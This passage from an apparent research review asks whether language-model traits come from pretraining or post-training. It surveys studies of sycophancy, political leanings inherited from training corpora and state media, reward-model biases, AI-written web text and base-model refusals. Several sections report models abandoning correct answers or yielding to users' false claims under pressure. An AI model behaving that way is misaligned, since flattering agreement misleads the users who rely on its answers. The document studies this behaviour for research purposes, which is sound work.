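| Base model | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4 | In the prompt | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Assistant | 2, 4, 6, 10, 16 | In the prompt | 3 | 1 of 5 |
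| Base model | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4 | In a reply | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Assistant | 2, 4, 6, 10, 16 | In a reply | 12 | 4 of 5 |

Researchers can count sycophancy correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about whether post-training reduced it, depending on where they put the claim. The rate falls from 60 to 20 percent when the claim is in the prompt, even though the claim influences the assistant more than the base model, but rises to 80 percent when the claim is in a reply.

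Real models resemble this example. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the versions developed from it. They used multiple-choice questions and read each option's probability directly from the model. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. Models with larger leads changed their answers less often when a user's claim appeared in the prompt, but the claim pushed them no less. Their larger leads make both right and wrong answers harder for a user to change.

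*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger set of 56 open models. On identical questions, instruction-tuned models flipped to a false answer under pressure 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 23.3 percent for base models. Instruction tuning increased the true answer's lead over the false one by a median of 10.75 in log-odds. The shift caused by pressure also grew, by 2.67, but the difference was not detectable relative to the spread of each model's leads. Instruction tuning therefore made the models less likely to flip, but it did not reduce how far pressure moved them. In 6 of 23 pairs, the instruction-tuned model was easier to flip than its base model under the most effective kind of pressure, and the models in five of those pairs had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

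### Deference in base models

Every base model that Yao and colleagues tested deferred to a claim in the prompt. Part of this is hardly deference, because mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that B was right. In base models, a claim by a stranger who is almost always wrong had about the same effect as this mention, while a claim by a professor or the user had a larger effect, by roughly 1 in log-odds.

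That extra push is small but follows a consistent ranking. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between suggestions, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, or "I'm quite sure" against "might be". They checked whether each base model and its released version ranked the two in the same order. Across all lineages and four sets of questions, the order matched in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training often increased the differences between sources but seldom reversed them. Several developers are unlikely to have arrived at the same ranking independently of pretraining, so pretraining is probably the source of this part of sycophancy.

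In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers. In four of five model families, the base model gave in to the cues on less than 5 percent as many questions as the instruction-tuned model. OLMo 2's flip rate on questions it could answer rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

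Yao and colleagues think the two studies are compatible, because one counts how often answers flip and the other measures how strongly the cues push the models. But how firmly models hold their answers can't fully explain the difference. Base models hold their answers less firmly, so the same push should flip them more often, yet Gupta and colleagues found far fewer flips. The cues must have pushed the base models in that study very little, even though Yao and colleagues also tested four of the five.

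This may be partly because most of the cues weren't claims about the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that the user's suggested answer was the only cue that left a clear trace in the base models' internal activity. This fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model to register what people assert, and that post-training then makes it more responsive to many kinds of context.

The fifth base model, Qwen2.5, gave in more often than its instruction-tuned version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues mention this as a possible reason but couldn't test it.

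### Giving way after an objection

Yao and colleagues also let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply gives no reason to change the answer and suggests no alternative. They sorted the questions by how firmly the model held its answer. At nearly every level of firmness, the base models dropped at most 20 percent of their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 percent even on the fifth of questions where they were firmest.

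The training stage that introduces sycophancy depends on the developer. In Tülu 3, sycophancy was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then weakened it. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage.

When the user's reply named a wrong answer, most released models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. OLMo 2 abandoned all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the reply as evidence should be harder to move when it is more certain. Qwen2.5's assistant was harder to move when it was more certain, so post-training doesn't inevitably produce compliance.

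The evidence that base models don't tend to abandon their answers after a bare challenge is weaker than the evidence that they defer to claims. It comes from only three base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter after the objection. However, Genadi and colleagues, whom Yao and colleagues cite, found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers after such a challenge.

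### The same amount on different questions

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* covers far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. Each test begins with a short moral scenario. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to them. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict (for example, that this was wrong) so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion, objects without giving a reason, or makes a neutral remark. The model then gives a second verdict.

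The neutral remark is an important control. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B changed the planted verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark. Without the control, much of this instability would look like sycophancy, so the researchers count only the additional changes that pressure causes.

In most lineages, models yielded to both opinions and objections before post-training, but the habit began at different points:

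- K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available checkpoint and showed no clear trend through 53 checkpoints.
- OLMo 3 7B changed abruptly in midtraining. Within 2,000 steps of the start of that stage, which introduced instruction data, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points.
- Apertus 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised the effect from 10 to 27 points, even though its pretraining data included some instruction-style text.

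This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding about bare objections. Planted verdicts could explain some of the difference, because a model may give up an answer more readily if someone else wrote it. Moral questions may also be easier to reconsider than factual ones.

OLMo 3's jump complicates any account that sharply separates post-training from earlier training. The model was still learning to predict text, but some of that text now resembled the conversations that developers use for SFT. A small, identifiable body of data may therefore have caused most of the increase, as the concentrated account predicts. The researchers caution that several things changed at once, so they can't attribute the jump to any one of them.

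The average amount of yielding typically changed by only 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some cases and falling in others. These similar averages are weak evidence of inheritance, because the questions on which the base model yielded usually did little to predict those on which the released model did. The researchers measured how strongly each model yielded on each of 240 questions, and tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern predicted the released model's. After they accounted for the verdicts that each checkpoint tended to change without pressure, the base model's pattern typically reduced the remaining prediction error by only 3 percent, and by no more than 31 percent in any of the 29 lineages compared.

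Most of the final pattern formed in post-training. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models, the SFT checkpoint removed 39 to 89 percent of the error. Two assistants made from the same base model can also be vulnerable to quite different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant were both made from the Llama 3.1 base model. When the user called the peanut cookies acceptable, the chance that the assistant changed its verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent for Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 percent for Meta's assistant.

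A released model could still inherit its general tendency to yield from the base model, while post-training determines where that tendency appears. But the two models' habits could also be unrelated and have similar averages by coincidence, which SmolLM3's fall and recovery on SycEval makes a real possibility. Developers trained five versions of OLMo 3 7B from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, skipping SFT. For these versions, using the base model's pattern as a predictor removed between 33 and 94 percent of the error on a broader set of pressures. The pattern can evidently survive further training, which suggests that SFT is why it nearly disappears in other models.

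### Trait directions early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found the earliest sign of sycophancy, a usable direction in the model's internal activity, within the first 0.22 percent of OLMo 3's pretraining. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, the researchers described a sycophantic character called Alex and let the model write what Alex would do. They then compared the model's activity on these texts with its activity on texts about a character with the opposite trait. This method works only once the model can write coherent text, so the direction may have existed earlier.

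The early direction only roughly matched the one at the end of pretraining. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would be close to 0. Traits also developed at different speeds. A direction for evil was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while one for humor barely worked at the end of pretraining. Results were broadly similar in Apertus 8B, where the directions already existed in the first public checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining.

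Adding the sycophancy direction to OLMo 3's activity had less effect after preference training than before it. But Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the same stage made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer. A direction that forms early is therefore a poor predictor of how the finished assistant will behave when a user objects.

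The timing puts a rough limit on how few documents the direction could have come from. If documents appear in random order, there is an 80 percent chance that none of a given 100 appears in the first 0.22 percent of training. A genre of a million documents would have about 2,200 there. So a handful of texts is an unlikely source, but a genre such as fan letters or customer-service scripts could have supplied the direction just as easily as the corpus as a whole.

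### A late habit with a diffuse source

The study by Blank and colleagues also shows that a trait can appear late and still have a diffuse source. They asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions and objected to its correct answers in 11 ways. The model gave in 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after preference training, and later reinforcement learning had little effect. On SycEval, preference training raised the score by only 3.3 points, perhaps because four rounds of objections already overturned most answers after SFT.

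In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the preferred reply comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is usually better, but it also gives in to users 22.5 times as often. A model that Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs gave in 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when they swapped the preferred and rejected replies.

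Across training runs with 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76 percent of the variation in the students. This may be why other studies find inconsistent effects of preference training. Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from a larger pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy, while replies from the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

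The replies in the preference data contain almost nothing that looks like giving in to users. Only 4 percent of the conversations have more than one turn. A user corrects a fact in 11 of these, and the assistant doesn't wrongly back down in any of them. Preferred replies didn't agree with users more often than rejected ones. Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000 pairs that Goodfire's probe method ranked as most responsible for the behavior, but it remained, although the same method had worked for compliance with harmful requests.

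A deletion could fail because the ranking was poor, but another result doesn't depend on a ranking. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the Qwen half produced the full effect, so more than 70 percent of the preference data was unnecessary. This is redundancy, claim (b), in data that the model saw only after pretraining. It is also a good example of claim (c), since the model learned to back down by training on replies in which nobody backs down.

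When sycophancy appears is therefore poor evidence of how widely its causes are spread. Finding deference in base models is evidence against explaining sycophancy by post-training alone, at least for that part of it. But the deference could come from the whole corpus, from a few genres of conversation or, in recent models, from assistant-style text in the pretraining data. None of these studies removed any of that text and retrained the model, so their results can't distinguish between these sources.

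## Do models' opinions mirror the people who wrote the corpus?

Researchers can compare a model with its corpus more closely on opinions than on sycophancy. They can classify a web page as for or against free childcare and then ask a model for its view, but it is hard to say how sycophantic a page is. In its simplest form, the diffuse account predicts that a model's opinions are an average of the opinions in its training text.

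### Three populations

That average may be far from public opinion, because a model learns only from the text that developers keep after filtering for quality. The people who wrote that text differ from online writers as a whole, who in turn differ from the general public.

Suppose 100 people have a view on a new tax:

- Seventy never write online, and 28 of them support the tax.
- Twenty write 5 pages each, and 10 of them support it.
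- Ten write 90 pages each, and 8 of them support it.

A quality filter then keeps 60 percent of the pages that support the tax and 30 percent of those that oppose it, perhaps because more of the opponents write on forums to which the filter gives low scores.

| What one counts | Support for the tax |
|---|---|
| All 100 people | 46% |
| The 30 people who write online | 60% |
| The 1,000 pages they write | 77% |
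| The 531 pages that pass the filter | 87% |

Support nearly doubles even though nobody has changed their mind. If a model reproduced its training text perfectly, its output would support the tax 87 percent of the time and would look badly biased compared with an opinion poll.

Real corpora also contain much more text from some sources than from others. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of an open web corpus for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the total but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites,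 so most of this text had spread elsewhere. Counting documents would make its influence look diffuse, even though much of the text traces back to a single institution. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora.

### Giving a model an opinion poll

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they left out the option to refuse and compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it.

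Their measure takes the order of the answers into account, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". It uses the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps. With N answers, the similarity on one question is

1 − W/(N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

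For example, suppose the public splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four answers, and a model gives each answer 25 percent. Matching the public requires moving 15 points from the last answer to the first (three steps) and 5 points from the third to the second (one step). W is then 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.5, and the similarity is 0.83. A model that always chose the most popular answer would score 0.67.

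All nine models matched the public's opinions less closely than any of 60 demographic groups did. The base models were closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to people who were liberal, wealthy and well educated, which roughly fits what OpenAI had reported about the workers who rated its models' replies. All the models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

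The invented example is a reason for caution about the base models. Their similarity to groups from very conservative to very liberal was always between 0.77 and 0.82. A model with no opinions could score about the same by spreading its probability evenly across the answers, and it would also seem closest to whichever group is most divided.

The shift toward liberals is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally similar to very conservative people (0.772) and liberals (0.774). For text-davinci-003, a feedback-trained model, the score was 0.661 for very conservative people and 0.721 for liberals. Both scores are lower, probably because this model typically put over 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, but the score for very conservative people dropped about twice as much.

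Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of OpenAI's raters were over 65. That can't fully explain why models match older people's opinions poorly, because the base models had no raters. Older people may also write less of the web, as in the tax example, though the researchers didn't measure who wrote the training text.

### Later surveys and their problems

All nine models are now obsolete. Later studies still find that chat assistants lean left on questionnaires, but also that questionnaires hardly work on base models. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), a base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and its instruction-tuned version answered "no" to 1,156. *MillStone* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Rozado that found base models relatively neutral and fine-tuned ones left-leaning. That finding may not support the post-training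 account, because a base model that answers erratically will seem neutral whatever it has learned.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well five base models and their instruction-tuned versions predicted what political parties had written or said, instead of asking the models questions. For party manifestos in ten languages, they ranked five families of parties by how predictable their text was. A family could score from 0 to 4, and a model that treated all families equally would give each a 2.

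Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and conservatives usually came second, with 2.4 to 3.1. Parties further to the left scored 1.5 to 2.2, and nationalist and radical-right parties scored 0.4 to 0.8. In a separate set of European Parliament speeches, the results for base and tuned models correlated at 0.99, so instruction tuning hardly changed which parties a model predicts well.

The models therefore favor mainstream parties over radical ones more than they favor left over right. This could be because the models average their training text by volume, and text in the style of large, established parties is probably more common. But a model can predict a speech well without tending to agree with it, and some parties may use more unusual words, which would make their speeches harder to predict.

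### What open corpora contain

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared training text and model directly. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose training data are public and don't overlap. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of up to 500,000 documents from each dataset, leaving out code, mathematics and text in other languages than English.
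2. Have two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.
3. Have another model judge whether documents support or oppose eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictions on migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's stance is (S − O)/(S + O), which runs from −1 to 1.
4. Ask the trained models whether they agree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each statement had six wordings and 12 sets of instructions, and the models answered each combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement.

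| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset leans left, and the post-training data lean furthest. The true skew may be larger, because in a hand-labelled set of news articles, the classifier identified only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones but 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. It also labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as partisan. Such errors could matter a great deal in a corpus that is about 95 percent neutral, although text such as recipes is easier to recognize as neutral than news is. A separate check, using the known leanings of news outlets,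 found the same imbalance in the three datasets that record web addresses.

Filtering seems to matter less than in the tax example. The Falcon2 and Pythia corpora, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated, skew somewhat further left than OLMo 3's. But all four pretraining datasets lean the same way on every policy.

The models' stances closely followed those in their data. For OLMo 3, the correlation across the eight policies between the model's stances and those in the data for each training stage was 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

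OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way politically as the finished assistant, only less consistently. This counts against the pure post-training account, at least for political opinions. It helps less in choosing between the diffuse and concentrated accounts. Political documents make up about 6 percent of OLMo 3's pretraining data. That is a lot of documents, but a classifier can find most of them. Nobody has removed them and retrained the model to see whether the rest of the data would produce the same opinions.

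### A model can match a corpus it never saw

The correlation would be more convincing if each model resembled its own corpus more than the others. But the stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model's correlation with one corpus is 0.92, its correlation with a second corpus that similar to the first must be at least

0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77

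even if the model never saw a word of it.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared eight models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with documents on the same subjects from training corpora. The answers of two OLMo versions correlated with their own training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. But the answers of six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and two other corpora, including those of GPT-4o, whose training data are secret.

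Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people surveyed about these cases, and mostly found no significant correlation. That fits the distinction between all people and the text that trains a model. The comparison is less clear for Llama 3 70B, which had a correlation of 0.53 with a stand-in for its corpus and 0.48 with Democrats. With only 32 cases, that difference could easily be chance.

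A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the opinions are. Suppose a corpus has a stance of 0.8 on each of four left-wing policies and −0.8 on each of four right-wing ones. A model with stances of 0.2 and −0.2 would correlate perfectly with it, and so would a model with stances of 1 and −1. With eight policies that mostly divide left from right, the correlation largely shows that both the text and the model lean left. It is weak evidence that a model reproduces the balance of opinion on each issue.

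### Training on partisan text

Changing the training text is a better test of whether it shapes a model's opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and from Reddit, all about the same size. They then gave the models the Political Compass test, which has 62 statements and scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

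Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. Training RoBERTa on left-wing Reddit posts produced the largest shift, moving its social score from 2.97 (fairly conservative) to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news changed it by 0.64. Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

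These shifts are in the direction that averaging predicts. They may be small because the original corpus still dominated, as one would expect if opinions come from a very large number of documents. But Feng and colleagues had also removed hateful posts, so the added text was milder than what partisans actually write.

Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment with better controls. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, or random web pages. Each model then went through ordinary post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction, so part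 of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind.

Llama 2 was easy to influence, probably because it had been trained on little Chinese text before. As with the synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, a small, uniform body of text had a large effect that English post-training did not erase.

Waight and colleagues asked nine people to compare commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of cases. Across 37 countries, models also wrote more favorably about a government in the country's own language when the country's media were less free. These results are consistent with state media influencing the models, but they are only correlations. People who write in Chinese might be more favorable to China even without state media.

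In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the US coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. The two copies gave similar answers to nine political questions, although averaging might predict different answers if the model had learned that fans in these regions tend to vote differently. The training also made the models less coherent, so it may have been too crude to reveal a subtle association.

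### The opinions of reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model stands in for the human raters. Developers train it to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Reward models usually start out as language models, so opinions from the corpus could influence scores that are supposed to represent human judgment.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every word in its vocabulary. Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". Llama-based models scored words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", higher than Gemma-based models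 did. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical preference data. The gap shrank during roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove it, and even that many weren't enough to largely remove the gap between either model and one built on Qwen. This is evidence against Hubinger's view that post-training swamps the prior, though 100,000 pairs is modest for a large developer.

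An average over human writing can explain these results only if Google and Meta trained on different mixtures of text. They probably did, but neither company has published its corpus, so outsiders can't check whether Gemma's contained more about love.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the survey groups that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The reward models best matched people from the American South with little formal education, and the order of the groups from most to least similar was broadly the same across models. The best-matched people are closer to the low-income groups that the base models matched than to the wealthy liberals whom OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled, which could mean that reward models inherit opinions from pretraining. It could also be the same artifact as before, because a reward model that gives all answers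 similar scores will seem closest to the most divided groups.

### What averaging can't explain

A model that averaged many people's opinions should give answers at least as varied as theirs. But text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 percent of its probability to approving of Joe Biden, which is more agreement than the survey found in any group, including Democrats. For eight of the nine questions in the sports experiment, the model also put over 95 percent of its probability on a single answer before any of the new training.

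The mathematics of reinforcement learning may explain this. In the idealized form that Christian and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a base model divides 60 to 40 between two answers, and the reward multiplies the odds of the first by 100. The odds become 6,000 to 40, so the first answer has a probability of 99.3 percent. If the base model had been divided 40 to 60, the same reward would have raised the first answer to 98.5 percent, so the finished model would have almost the same opinion whichever side the corpus favored.

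Post-training also makes models give more neutral answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts and found that after instruction tuning, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent in Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in Qwen. People rarely write online that they have no view on a political question, so the corpus is an unlikely source of this change.

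Models' answers also depend on who asks and how, whereas a simple average gives one answer to each question. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a score from a single prompt reflects the model's own tendency, its accommodation to whoever seems to be asking, and the choice of questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that the language was one of the largest influences on their position, especially on economic matters.

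*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models leaned left on a questionnaire about Swiss politics, as in earlier studies. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties. Two of the models voted "no" on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, about as often on progressive ones as on conservative ones.

The mixture of personas could explain some of this. A question in Chinese should give more weight to people who write in Chinese, and a referendum may bring out a different kind of author than an abstract statement about fairness. But, as with emergent misalignment, this explanation is hard to test unless someone first measures what those authors wrote. It also doesn't fit the two models that nearly always voted "no", or the base model that answered "no" 1,222 times, since no group of voters rejects proposals regardless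 of their content.

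## Chatbot text on the web, and models trained without it

Chatbots have written a growing share of the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a model can reproduce patterns in its training text without revealing much about people. If a new base model agrees too readily with users, it may have learned this from human writing or from text written by an earlier assistant. Models trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release can help distinguish these sources.

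### How much of the web chatbots have written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a language model had written or edited the text on about 24 percent of web pages in August 2026. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive supplies much of the text that language models learn from. The share was close to zero before 2022. It has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies it was about 11 percent then.

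Other estimates range from 10 to 50 percent, partly because they measure different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, sampled 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles, sorted by publication date. Dolezal and colleagues studied newly published websites; their abstract appears in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026).

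| Who measured it | What they counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
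| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

Chatbot text makes up a higher share of new pages than of the whole web, because any snapshot of the web also contains many old pages. Graphite found that the share among new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. The share across the whole web can still rise as new pages accumulate.

The 10 and 33 percent figures for English pages are harder to reconcile, since both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged. It also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's account of the method. Visokay and colleagues seem to have used a more sensitive setting, because in their study the detector flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, presumably nearly all by mistake.

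They corrected for such false alarms and for AI text that the detector missed. In simplified form, the true share is

p = (F − f)/(s − f)

where F is the share of pages flagged, f is the share of human pages flagged by mistake, and s is the share of AI pages that the detector catches. In tests on English text written entirely by language models, s was about 72.5 percent. With f at 4.5 percent, a detector that flags 25 percent of pages therefore implies a true share of 30 percent.

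Applying the same s to the Pew figures raises the 10 percent estimate only to about 13 percent. The corrected figure would reach 33 percent only if the detector had missed more than 70 percent of the AI pages. Other differences, such as how each team treated lightly edited or very short pages, probably explain part of the gap.

The detector makes many more errors outside English. It flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual pages from before 2022, and it caught only 36 percent of AI text in a test on other languages. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 17 percent for pages without any English therefore depends heavily on the correction. Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged less than 2 percent of older articles and missed few of the 6,000 articles that the agency generated with recent models. But Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, which are probably harder to detect.

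These figures don't measure the share of AI text in a training corpus, because developers combine old and new snapshots and discard many of the pages. If developers favor well-known sites, they will collect less AI text, since the share is 11.6 percent on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5 percent on the least linked.

### Models that give another chatbot's name

Some models name a competitor's chatbot when asked who they are. Their developers have no reason to teach them this, so the likely source is text that other chatbots wrote.

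The post *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a test of 102 models, 36 of which claimed to be a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, said it was ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. A larger test of 190 models, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, found that about 60 percent gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1 percent of its answers. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, claimed to be Wenxin, a Baidu model.

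These are mostly finished assistants, which could have learned the wrong name in post-training from replies written by another company's model. A base model is a better test because it hasn't been through post-training. In *Llama-3-8B thinks it is built by OpenAI*, Yuchen Lin posted a conversation in which the base version of Meta's model said that a team at OpenAI had created it. Lin reported that it often said this. But Lin's demonstration puts sample conversations before the user's question, which may have steered the model toward a ChatGPT-like character. Readers of the post also disagreed about where the model had learned the claim. One suspected that Meta had included chat data in pretraining, and another suggested that the claim came from web pages that quote ChatGPT.

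The name a model gives itself is a clue to which persona it is writing as, though a name is a single fact rather than a disposition. *Who do LLMs self identify as* offers an explanation much like the mixture of personas. Soon after ChatGPT's release, it was almost the only AI assistant in the corpus, so models trained as assistants tended to name OpenAI as their maker. As more assistants appeared in the corpus, the name came to depend on context, and models are now more likely to identify as DeepSeek when the conversation is in Chinese.

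Models that rarely give a wrong name may still have absorbed other traits from chatbot text. Developers have an obvious reason to correct a wrong name, but less reason to correct a turn of phrase or a habit of reassuring people.

### Refusals before and after ChatGPT

Base models from before and after ChatGPT can be compared by how often they refuse requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted replies that opened with phrases like "I cannot" or "As an AI" as refusals. The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90 percent.

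Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT and might have learned to refuse from its responses. The third, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release, yet it also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while many from the newer base models resembled a chat assistant's.

The models also differed internally. When the researchers removed a single direction from the activity of the Qwen and Gemma base models, the models almost stopped refusing, as the chat versions do when it is removed from them. This didn't work on LLaMA 1. Strengthening LLaMA 1's own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusal", a response to the effect that the model doesn't understand the request or can't do it.

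Human writing therefore seems enough to make a model refuse some harmful requests, while text from other AI assistants may supply the familiar wording of refusals. One reader pointed out that human assistants often refuse to do harmful things, and another expected a character labelled "henchman" to be less scrupulous. This fits the diffuse account well. It needn't conflict with Rosser and Lee's conclusion that fine-tuning taught OLMo 3 to refuse, because they looked for refusals that also suggest an alternative, not blunt ones.

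Pythia 12B, which also predates ChatGPT, refused only 13 percent of the requests. It refused all of them, often incompetently, when the prompt opened with a line describing the assistant as helpful and polite. The exact rates are unreliable because they depend so much on the prompt. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so the differences may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could make refusals more likely even without any chatbot text in the data.

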